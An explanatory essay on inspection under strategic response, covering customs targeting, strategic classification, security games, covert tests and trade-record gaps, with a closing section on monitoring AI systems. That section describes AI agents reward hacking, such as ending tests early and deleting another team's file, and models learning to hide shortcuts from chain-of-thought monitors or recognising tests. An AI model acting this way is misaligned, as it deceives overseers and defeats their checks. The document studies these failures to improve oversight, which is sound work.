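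Suppose customs has 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk consignments and can make 60 inspections. As in the inspection game, a smuggler gains 10 from a load that gets through and loses 90 if caught, and an inspection finds contraband 80% of the time. The smuggler's expected gain at inspection rate q is therefore 10 − 80q. A high-risk smuggler can pass as low-risk at an extra cost of 4, perhaps by using another company's name or another route.

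| Division of the 60 inspections | Low-risk rate | High-risk rate | Gain without disguise | Gain with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on high-risk group | 0% | 60% | −38.0 | 6.0 |
| Square-root rule, for 100 times the risk | 3.2% | 31.6% | −15.3 | 3.5 |
| Equal rates | 6% | 6% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Small gap | 5.5% | 10.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A smuggler who knows the rates chooses the option with the larger gain in the last two columns. If every inspection goes to the high-risk group, the smuggler gains 6.0, more than the 5.2 under equal rates. Starting from equal rates, the best division in the table moves only 4.5 inspections from the low-risk group to the high-risk group and cuts the gain to 1.6.

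To find the largest gap that customs can sustain, let s be the cost of the disguise, and let q_H and q_L be the high-risk and low-risk inspection rates. The smuggler has no reason to switch as long as

g − q_H d(g + p) ≥ g − q_L d(g + p) − s,

which rearranges to

q_H − q_L ≤ s / (d(g + p)).

Here the gap in inspection rates can be at most 4/80, or five percentage points. If customs widens it further, smugglers who can afford the disguise leave the high-risk group, and the additional inspections there fall on honest importers and the remaining smugglers. The limit does not depend on how much the groups differ in risk. Even if a feature predicted smuggling perfectly in past data, it supports targeting only to the extent that it is expensive to fake.

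None of the divisions in the table would stop this smuggler, since even the best one leaves a small gain. To deter high-risk smugglers completely, customs must inspect 12.5% of the high-risk group and 7.5% of the low-risk group, or 80 inspections in total. Inspecting both groups at the same rate would take 125. If the disguise cost 8 instead of 4, customs would need only 35 inspections. However, someone who smuggles from the low-risk group without needing a disguise still expects to gain 4 when customs inspects only 7.5% of that group. The calculation therefore suits a trade in which few smugglers start out looking low-risk.

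Some features are much harder to fake than others. A smuggler can rewrite a vague description of the goods in seconds, but needs a decade to build a ten-year record of honest trade. Smugglers who buy their way into the low-risk group can spread a fixed cost over many loads. If an established company costs 40 to buy, the cost per load is 4 over ten loads but 0.4 over 100, and the sustainable gap falls from five percentage points to half a point. Smugglers can also use someone else's good record without paying for it. Martonosi and Barnett mention that terrorists might use innocent passengers to carry dangerous items unknowingly, and rip-on/rip-off smugglers use other people's containers in the same way.

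### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant then changes those features if the gain from doing so exceeds the cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will make any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

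The paper's opening example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success well. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, so a threshold of 100 admits children from homes with as few as 61. If the school raises the threshold to 139, only families that started with at least 100 will reach it. The school then admits the right children, but honest families with 100 to 138 books have to buy more.

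Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn such adjusted rules from data for certain kinds of cost, including costs like those in the book example. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They tested the method on real data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and used their model to simulate how spammers would respond. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of its cost was wrong.

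Customs can require five years of clean trade instead of three for trusted status, but it can't make a requirement stricter if importers meet it just by ticking a box. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, argue that a decision-maker can keep using such a feature by checking whether people report it truthfully. In one of their examples, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, exaggerate income at a cost of 0.3, or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a liar who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who isn't. If the lender checks 5% of claims, the expected cost of misreporting assets rises only to 0.3, and the applicant lies. If the lender checks 40%, it rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

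In general, checks deter a false claim when

probability of detection × stakes ≥ saving from faking.

Misreporting assets saves 0.4, so a checking rate of 20% is enough. Checking more often catches nobody, while any errors in the checks still harm honest applicants. This is a reason for customs to verify the features that give a consignment a low score, for example by visiting a supplier or confirming who owns a company. These checks differ from searching for contraband, and they may save more work than they create, as the drop from 80 to 35 inspections in the two-group example suggests.

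### Security games in use

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a random schedule for guarding several targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities chooses where to strike. This is inspector leadership with targets of different value. Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals, which an attacker values at 10 and 4, and a guarded terminal is safe. If the patrol always guards the more valuable terminal, the attacker gets 4 from the other. If the patrol chooses by coin toss, the attacker expects 5 from the more valuable terminal. If it guards the more valuable terminal with probability 5/7, the attacker expects about 2.9 from either. As with the two groups of consignments, the defender favours the more important target only until the attacker would prefer the other.

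The patrol system at Los Angeles airport, ARMOR, works this way. Police began using it in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Airport safety experts supplied the values of the targets. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years, but that its developers found it especially hard to evaluate because attacks are so rare. The U.S. Coast Guard tested a similar system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston and found that the new schedules eliminated the patterns in earlier ones and sent more patrols to valuable sites. These results show that the patrols became harder to predict, but not whether they deterred anyone.

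Fare evasion is common enough to allow a better test of inspection schedules. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a field experiment with a system called TRUSTS. The experiment compared schedules generated using a security game with random schedules that officers improved using what they knew in real time. The game-theoretic schedules did significantly better. This is direct evidence that weighted randomisation can beat simpler randomisation combined with human judgement, though fare dodgers have less to gain from studying the schedule than a smuggling group does.

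### What secrecy protects, and for how long

In the two-group example, the smuggler knows the inspection rates. Suppose instead that customs secretly puts all 60 inspections on the high-risk group, while smugglers believe that it examines 6% of everything. They see no reason to pay for a disguise, and customs catches 48% of their loads. If they learn the real rates, they pay the 4 for a disguise and customs catches none. Secrecy can therefore make a lopsided division of inspections very productive for a while, but the division with a small gap between the two groups' rates would work just as well if customs published it.

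Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, measured how quickly outsiders can learn from decisions. They used simulated applicants and three real datasets, on house prices, credit and card fraud. The applicants started with a list of rules that the decision-maker might be using. They applied one at a time and told each other the outcomes, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, hiding a fixed rule worked at least as well as announcing that the decision-maker would choose at random between two rules. On the card-fraud data, the benefit of hiding the fixed rule disappeared within 100 reports.

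The announced random choice kept its advantage. Applicants knew both rules but not which one would apply to them. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, and fooling either rule takes effort equivalent to 1.5. An applicant who faces one known rule will make that effort. If the decision-maker picks one of two rules at random, and fooling both takes too much effort for anyone, the same effort brings only a half chance of acceptance, worth 1, so the applicant doesn't try. Mixtures of two decision trees were 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single rule when the difficulty of gaming was most favourable. They gave no benefit when gaming was very hard or so easy that everyone could do it, and adding more trees helped little.

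Customs could apply this by building two good models that rely on different features and picking one at random for each consignment. The figure of 100 reports should not be taken as an estimate for smuggling. Real smugglers don't start with a list of candidate models, and they have to risk a consignment for each observation. The simulated rules also never changed, whereas customs retrains its models. On the other hand, a busy broker sees the outcomes of hundreds of consignments through ordinary work.

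Customs would have to keep drawing at random even when it has a reason to stop, as with an announced inspection rate. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) prove that in many simple cases a random rule that beats the best fixed one is unstable, because the decision-maker would do better to drop it once people have responded. They suggest limiting the information available to the classifier, since the decision-maker can't go back on randomness that comes from noisy data.

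### When disclosure helps

Secrecy can hurt the authority as well as the people it judges. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the additional prediction error when a rule designed to withstand gaming is hidden rather than published, and they give conditions under which it is positive. In the book example, if the school sets its threshold at 139 but families believe it is 100, families with 100 to 138 books see no need to buy more, and the school rejects children it wanted to admit. An honest importer who doesn't know which documents would lower a risk score is in a similar position.

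Two studies of rules that a decision-maker keeps updating also favour openness. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current rule respond to an average of past ones, which can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that a decision-maker who picks a rule at random can benefit from revealing it before people respond. This works because the decision-maker's interests partly overlap with theirs, as a school's do with a good student's. The second result should not be applied to contraband, because revealing the chosen rule would give smugglers the kind of inside information that corrupt officers gave them in Rotterdam.

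Deterrence depends on the inspection rate that smugglers believe they face. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that a hidden audit deters less than an announced one if people underestimate how likely it is. Suppose customs examines 12.5% of consignments, enough to remove the gain from smuggling, but smugglers think the figure is 8%. They expect to gain 3.6 and smuggle anyway, so customs should announce the rate. If they think it is 20%, customs does better to say nothing, at least until smugglers have seen enough consignments go unopened to correct their estimate.

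Customs can therefore publish some parts of the selection rule and hide others. If it announces a minimum inspection rate for every group, including trusted traders, smugglers will know that no group is safe. The model's exact weights are worth keeping secret for as long as possible, but the inspection plan should still work if they leak.

### The case for profiling

The Carnival Booth analysis found that profiling could do worse than random selection, but it assumed a fixed profile and a fixed response to it. In *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, the authority adjusts its screening to allow for attackers who game the profile. Profiling then does at least as well as no profiling on the cost of security, the share of normal passengers inspected and the share of attackers caught, and the benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to game. This is presumably partly because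 an authority that makes the best use of a profile can give a poor one little weight. A real authority may overestimate its profile and rely on it too much, so it could still do worse than it would without profiling.

How staff use a profile also matters. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (2010) models CAPS, an early airline profiling system under which staff searched everyone the profile flagged and sent the rest through a scanner. This improves on having no profile only if the profile is good enough relative to the scanner. With a very good scanner, it can make everything worse, including detection and inconvenience to passengers. If each group instead goes through a scanner with different settings, profiling reduces inconvenience and improves overall welfare even when the scanners are very good. Similarly, a port could require less evidence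 from an X-ray image before officers open high-risk containers than before they open low-risk ones.

Targeting works best when people don't change their behavior in response to it. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police who frisked even the people least likely to carry a weapon more than 40% of the time. If officers had frisked only high-risk people, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, and they would have searched fewer people from minority groups. This calculation assumes that the policy wouldn't affect who carries a weapon, but some people might start to carry one if they knew that the police would never frisk them.

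Smugglers probably fall somewhere between these cases. With all 60 inspections on the high-risk group, customs catches 48% of the loads from smugglers who don't disguise themselves and none from those who do. The division with a small gap catches 8.4% of undisguised loads. Concentrating inspections catches more high-risk smugglers unless over 82% of them adapt. The share who adapt is likely to grow over time, as it did among the Chilean vendors who kept selling hake.

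## How an inspectorate estimates what it misses

To judge whether a selection rule still works, customs needs to know how much contraband gets past it. Seizure records don't show this because they include only what officers found. Inspectorates can estimate the rest by examining consignments at random, trying to smuggle test items past their own staff, inserting fake threats into X-ray images, or comparing their import records with other countries' export records.

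### Why seizures don't measure success

The number of seizures is a product of four quantities:

seizures = N × v × q × d.

N is the number of consignments, v is the share that contain contraband, q is the share of those that are inspected, and d is the probability that an inspection finds the contraband. Customs knows N and the number of seizures, but v, q and d can change without anyone noticing.

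Suppose customs handles a million consignments a year, and seizures fall from 400 to 200. At least three different stories fit.

| | v | q | d | Seizures | Loads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1% | 5% | 80% | 400 | 9,600 |
| This year, if half the smugglers gave up | 0.5% | 5% | 80% | 200 | 4,800 |
| This year, if smugglers learned to avoid selection | 2% | 1.25% | 80% | 200 | 19,800 |
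| This year, if officers searched less carefully | 1% | 5% | 40% | 200 | 9,800 |

A rise in seizures could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. According to the White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments after release in the 526 days following the January 2025 inauguration, compared with 93,744 in the 526 days before it. The government had strengthened enforcement, but it had also raised tariffs by different amounts for different countries, which made evasion more profitable. The White House accepts that nobody can yet determine the net effect. The duty assessed rose more slowly than the number of shipments, so the average fell from about $102,000 to $80,000 per shipment. Officers may have been reaching smaller cases, or more people may have been evading small amounts.

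In WCO News, the Secretary General of the World Customs Organization attributes recent results partly to greater vigilance and partly to criminals' continuing use of every mode of transport. Reported cases of new psychoactive substances more than doubled in 2025, to 7,721, but the figure alone is not enough to tell how much of the increase came from each cause.

### Random examinations

If customs picks consignments at random, the share in which officers find something is an estimate of v × d, where v is the share of consignments that contain contraband and d is the chance that officers find it when they examine one. The selection rule no longer affects the result, so random examinations reveal contraband that the rule misses, but not contraband that officers fail to find even when they open the container.

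A run of clean examinations is weaker evidence than it seems. The probability of finding nothing in n random examinations is

(1 − vd)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nvd).

This falls to 5% when nvd is about 3, so with 95% confidence

v < 3/(nd).

If 3,000 random examinations find no violations and detection is perfect, the violation rate v could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 bad consignments in a million. If officers detect only half of the violations, that upper limit doubles to 2,000. Even with perfect detection, it would take 300,000 examinations without a violation to show that fewer than ten consignments in a million are bad. Random checks are therefore good at measuring common violations, such as wrong tariff codes, and poor at measuring rare ones, such as cocaine in containers.

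The US Department of Agriculture runs a long-standing programme of this kind to measure how often travellers and cargo bring in prohibited plant and animal products or pests. The *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report* from APHIS, the department's inspection service, sets the standard sample at 300 customs declarations a month for most airport terminals and at least ten vehicles a day for most land crossings. Officers search all the baggage of everyone selected.

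| Share with a violation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | 8% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Vehicles, northern border | 14% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Vehicles, southern border | 9% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Mail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Perishable sea cargo | 5% | 7% | 8% | 3% |

The years are US fiscal years. The cargo figure is the share of inspections after which officers had to treat, destroy or return the goods. The jump at the northern border could reflect more prohibited food or more thorough searches, since the rate includes d.

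At a true rate of 9%, a terminal's monthly figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and its annual figure about one. Cargo samples are much smaller. A seaport that examines two containers of perishable goods a week has about 104 results a year. At a rate of 3%, it can expect about three violations, which is too few to show whether one port is worse than another.

### What the sample leaves out

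A random sample describes only the traffic from which officers draw it. The agricultural programme samples vehicles only while a specialist is on duty, and its cargo samples exclude pre-cleared goods and goods in transit to other countries. In 2018 officials suspended random checks of truck cargo at six of the nine southern border ports listed for such checks so that they could test risk-based sampling. The checks remain suspended even though the trial has ended, so the programme's rate of 1% for that traffic comes from three ports.

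An estimate can leave out the most suspicious traffic. Goods can cross the United States "in bond", with no duty paid until they reach another port and none owed if they leave the country. A dishonest carrier can sell them along the way. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Improve its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2026) examined whether CBP knows how much revenue it loses this way. CBP had used a statistical sample of import declarations to estimate losses from trade violations at $90.55 million for fiscal year 2020, but goods that disappear in transit never get such a declaration. CBP later began sampling in-bond shipments too, but only those that had reached their destination.

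The auditors could not estimate the loss. CBP's original reports listed 1.23 million overdue records for the year, and revised versions listed 736,848. One of the two reports went from 516,080 records to zero, and staff could not explain why. Some overdue shipments had probably arrived without anyone updating the system, so these figures are not a count of thefts. CBP agreed with all four recommendations. It expects to deal with the faulty reports by the end of January 2027 and has promised to analyse the possible loss of revenue.

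### Auditing a targeting system

Random examinations also help an inspectorate check its risk scores. CBP's Automated Targeting System scores every arriving sea shipment by adding points for each rule its data trigger. Officers must normally hold high-risk shipments for examination, and they can choose others based on their own research. In *Supply Chain Security* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the part of the system that looks for terrorist weapons.

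The system had given a high-risk rating to 6.3% of the examined shipments that proved to contain a potential threat and to 3.6% of those that proved harmless. The score therefore distinguished the two groups only slightly, and officers had found nearly all the potential threats in shipments rated medium or low.

Because of selective labels, however, 6.3% is the system's high-risk share of the threats officers found, not of all threats. Suppose 1,000 shipments contain a threat and the system rates 20 of them as high risk. If officers examine all 20, and 300 of the other 980, high-risk shipments make up 6.3% of the threats found but only 2% of all threats. Another bias makes the score look worse than it is. Officers choose medium- and low-risk shipments partly because something else about them seems suspicious, so they find more threats there than they would by choosing at random.

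CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so the audit used "proxy" threats, which consultants had defined as shipments thought to resemble a weapon shipment in their physical features or in the behaviour behind them. The audit therefore could not test whether the score would identify a real weapon.

CBP had introduced the current version of its rules in early 2011 without checking whether it was more accurate than the old one, and first measured its performance 18 months later. Because CBP had set no target, GAO could not say whether 6.3% was low enough to require changes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, accepted both of GAO's recommendations. In May 2015 CBP adopted procedures that require staff to compare each proposed version with the existing one, and to review the rules if the rules miss a performance target for two quarters in a row. GAO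 then closed the recommendations as implemented, which confirms the change in procedures but does not show that the scores improved.

CBP also selects some shipments at random, and since 2008 a system for recording examination results has made it easier to compare random checks with targeted ones. At some ports, officers examined containers in a fixed pattern, such as every seventh one unloaded. This can work as a measurement if the unloading order is unrelated to the contents, but a smuggler who can influence the order could avoid examination.

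Good records matter as much as good sampling. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) found that CBP lacked accurate data on what had happened to its high-risk shipments, which were less than 1% of the total. A more recent GAO audit found that CBP did not collect complete data on security incidents involving members of its trusted-trader programme, or consistently investigate those incidents. Members are less likely to face security examinations, so incident reports are one of the few ways to learn what goes wrong.

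### Covert tests

In a covert test, the authority secretly tries to get planted contraband through its own screening. The share of attempts that staff stop directly estimates the chance of catching that kind of contraband. Unlike a random examination, a covert test can reveal what officers miss when they search, because the testers know what is there. It provides no information about the number of real smugglers.

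The best-known tests are at US airports, where the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests passenger screening by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). After tests in 2017, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. The results are classified, but International Airport Review repeats an ABC News source's claim that staff failed to stop about 80% of attempts. According to Good Morning America, the TSA said it agreed with the findings and would act on them.

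A figure from an unnamed source is weak evidence, but the TSA's own testers have also found serious problems. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that John Roth, then the DHS inspector general, told a House subcommittee in 2015 that the TSA's internal tests had produced poor results similar to the auditors'.

These tests also involve few attempts, so their estimates are imprecise. If staff stop all of 20 attempts, the true miss rate could still be 14%. If they miss 16 of the 20, it could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. But one attempt that gets through can prove that a weakness exists, which is often what testers want to know.

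Covert tests can find weaknesses that an agency then fails to fix. GAO's *Aviation Security*, for which auditors observed 26 of the TSA's own covert tests, concluded that the testing had improved but that the TSA's process for addressing weaknesses, set up in 2015, had not fully worked. The process "has not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities", according to a passage quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA’s Covert Testing Efforts*.

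The inspector general's latest published dispute with DHS concerns covert tests in 2025. In July, DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. On 26 August, the inspector general sent an urgent warning about a finding from the tests. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, cites press reports that some body scanners couldn't scan shoes. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that DHS then limited access to the finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA leadership.

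The final report came out within the government on 1 November 2025, and a formal reply was due by 30 January 2026. The TSA's acting head testified to having read and agreed with the report, and Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. But on 4 March the inspector general wrote that neither DHS nor the TSA had provided any evidence of this, and the recommendations remained officially unresolved. Spokespeople for DHS and the TSA called the report misleading and said the agencies had taken the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The restrictions also stopped the auditors from discussing the weakness with the agency that would have to fix it, though there are good reasons to keep a weakness secret from attackers.

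### Planted images

Covert tests are slow and expensive, so airports and some customs services also test analysts with software. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or other contraband into the X-ray image of a real, harmless load. If the analyst marks it, the software reveals that it was a test and records a success. At ten planted images a day, an analyst sees more than 2,000 in a year, which is enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within about two percentage points.

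The estimate covers only the analysts' step. Suppose the selection rule sends half of all contraband to the scanner, an image model flags 90% of that, and analysts recognise 87% of the flagged items. Customs would then catch at most 39% of the contraband. A covert test that sends a real package through the port could also reveal what the selection rule and the image model miss.

Planted images can also change the miss rate they are meant to measure. If they are indistinguishable from real ones and raise the share of images that show contraband from 0.2% to 1%, the analyst in the earlier example should miss 27% of real and planted items instead of 51%. This improvement lasts only as long as the planting continues. If the planted items look artificial, for example because the software didn't darken the image correctly when adding them, the analyst can learn to spot them by that flaw. The test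 score then rises, but the analyst misses as much real contraband as before.

### Exporters' and importers' records

None of these tests can measure evasion across a country's whole trade. One way to estimate it is to compare the exports one country reports with the imports its trading partner records. If the exporting country reports goods worth $100 million and the importing country records only $80 million, importers may have hidden the other $20 million to avoid duty.

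In 2025 China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States than US customs recorded as arriving, the largest gap so far. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) says as much as a quarter of China's shipments may have escaped tariffs. Fortune (2026) attributes the data to China's customs administration and the US Census Bureau.

Fraud is only one possible reason for a gap between the exports one country records and the imports the other records. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, the two countries may count small parcels differently, and exporters may overstate their sales to claim tax refunds. Analysts can check whether the gap is larger for goods with higher tariffs, since shipping delays have no obvious reason to be longer for heavily taxed goods. The comparison can also miss fraud altogether. Cocaine appears in neither country's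 records, and there is no gap if the exporter and importer use the same false invoice.

Rerouting is also hard to detect in trade records. A Chinese exporter may send goods to Vietnam, where a company relabels them as Vietnamese and ships them to the United States. China records an export to Vietnam and the US records an import from Vietnam, so their records of trade with each other show no gap. The White House compares five estimates of such rerouting and related trade. The lowest, from Goldman Sachs, is about $40 billion a year, and the highest, from the data company Altana, is $303 billion. The estimates use different definitions, and the highest is an upper limit on the trade that might be affected. With tariff differences of 25 to 45%, the lost duty would range from $10 billion to $136 billion. The White House uses these figures to argue for stronger enforcement, but it acknowledges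 that some of the trade moved for legitimate reasons. The estimates suggest that the problem may be large, but their range is too wide to tell whether enforcement reduced it by a tenth.

### Unknown concealments and recognised tests

Testers can plant only the concealments they think of. Suppose officers find 90% of contraband hidden in the ways that testers use, and 5% of contraband hidden in a new way. At first a tenth of smugglers use the new method, and later four-fifths do. The share of contraband that officers find falls from 82% to 22% in random examinations, but stays at 90% in covert tests. If 1% of consignments contain contraband throughout, 10,000 random examinations would produce about 82 finds at first and 22 later. Customs would conclude that smuggling had fallen by almost three-quarters, when smugglers had only changed methods.

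Even the shoe tests used a known concealment, since Richard Reid had hidden explosives in his shoes in 2001. Testers can do better if they are free to invent methods and some of them have not seen the screeners' manuals. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's mystery shoppers in Chile, for example, found hidden fish by asking for it.

A test also fails if staff recognise it. Defense Daily reports on a March 2009 inspector general's investigation into a message on the TSA's internal network that warned staff about covert testers. The message said that the testers were travelling as a couple with altered boarding passes, and that the woman's identity card showed someone of a different ethnicity. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests were compromised. If staff had then caught the testers, the results would have reflected the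 warning rather than their screening ability. AI developers face a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested.

Customs can learn about concealment methods it never tested from cases that began with criminal intelligence, as most of Lithuania's cigarette cases did. When police or informants uncover a load that has already crossed the border, analysts can look up its risk score, check whether anyone scanned it, and re-examine any image. These loads are not a random sample, because informants know some smuggling groups better than others, but they include methods that got past the selection rule and the staff in practice.

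## How AI systems respond to being monitored

Airport screeners who know that covert testers are coming can do better that day than on other days. An AI system that recognises a test may also do better during it, but its behaviour can come to evade a monitor even if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Training can make the behaviour a monitor flags less common without changing the behaviour it misses, and outside users can search for inputs that the monitor fails to catch.

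### What an oversight classifier reads

A deployed AI system leaves several records, including its outputs, which are the answers users see. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, also leaves a log of its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. An oversight classifier, often another language model, reads one or more of these records and scores or labels the behaviour. If the score passes a threshold, the developer's software can block the answer, stop the agent or send the case to a human reviewer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists several such layers, including safeguards that work while the model is running, monitoring after launch, and enforcement against users' accounts.

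AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model as a monitor when it tested whether AI models cheat. The monitor read all the reasoning and actions in each run, and labelled single actions as well as whole runs. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats its results as minimum figures. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own transcript-review tool, even though people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. Checking alerts by hand removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the monitor missed, because people only check what it flags (the selective labels problem).

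*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them. As with planted X-ray images, this check is reliable only for the kinds of shortcut that somebody thought to plant.

Monitors do much better when they can see a model's reasoning as well as its actions. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, used one model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. In one trick, the monitored model ended the tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor given only the actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). GPT-4o, an older model, could effectively monitor a more capable one.

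But a model's reasoning is an incomplete record. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only one time in four on average, Naru News reports. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues point out that even when the evidence is there, a monitor may fail to extract it, or may extract it and misjudge the case.

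Some researchers therefore look inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. Goodfire found a clear signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its purpose. A probe might still detect reward hacking after a model stops mentioning its shortcuts, though training against the probe could presumably make it less reliable too.

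### Cheating and avoiding a monitor

An AI agent can cheat on a task without trying to evade a monitor. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This is bad behaviour, but nothing in the example indicates that the agent would have acted differently if nobody had been watching.

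Here, a system avoids a monitor if its behaviour differs because of the monitor. Showing this requires comparing the same model with and without a sign that it is in a test, or comparing two similar training runs, only one of which penalises what the monitor flags. A high cheating rate in a single condition does not show that the monitor changed the system's behaviour.

Avoidance also doesn't have to involve intent. Training can favour behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag, even if the model has no representation of the monitor. When people search for inputs that pass, any intent is theirs. A model may be doing something like what a smuggler does only if it recognises a test and changes its behaviour for that reason, and even then the change could be a learned reflex.

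### Training that penalises what the monitor flags

The most detailed recent example comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

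*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's full report that clarifies these figures. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words about reward hacking appeared, not how often the model took shortcuts. Features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, so it was probably taking more shortcuts even though it mentioned them less.

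Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a fixed set of tasks at the start of training, and that this number grew by the same 26%. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught all the openly discussed shortcuts and no others would have raised 10% fewer alerts and missed four times as many shortcuts. A developer who counted alerts would have seen a modest improvement, much as Philippine customs would have if it had watched only small consignments.

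Google also had a comparable run from after "thought visibility was removed", presumably meaning that the grader no longer saw the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, since a general effect of training would have appeared in both runs. Still, Google analysed only one small run that it already had, and a run of another size or with another penalty might give quite different numbers. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning.

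OpenAI had found a similar effect in a deliberate test. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure was low. According to thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intent, and they still cheated substantially.

A simple invented model shows how both results can come from the same process. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more common. Let fᵢ be the share of attempts of kind i and Rᵢ the average reward for that kind. After one round of training,

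new fᵢ = fᵢRᵢ / (sum of fⱼRⱼ over all kinds j).

Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time and earn an average reward of 0.5. Shortcuts always fool the grader and earn 1, but the monitor catches those that appear in the model's reasoning and cuts their reward to 0.2.

| Round | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts | All shortcuts | Silent share of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 9% |
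| 1 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% | 15.4% | 98% |

For two rounds the penalty works, and cheating falls by almost half. Then silent shortcuts, which were present from the start and are not penalized, grow to make up most of the cheating. By the fourth round the monitor detects almost no cheating, although there is more than before training. The calculation does not assume that the model knows about the monitor. Without the penalty, shortcuts would have reached 66% by the same round, so the penalty did reduce cheating, but it also left the developer unable to see the cheating that remains.

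Real training changes many behaviours at once, and researchers have only begun to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to describe which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer who could measure these pressures early might notice silent shortcuts spreading in the second round, while the total still looks encouraging.

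### When a model recognises a test

For years, models seemed to react little to signs of a test, which gave evaluators some reassurance. When Anthropic asked in a 2025 pilot risk report whether deception could be distorting its results, it discussed its model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations.

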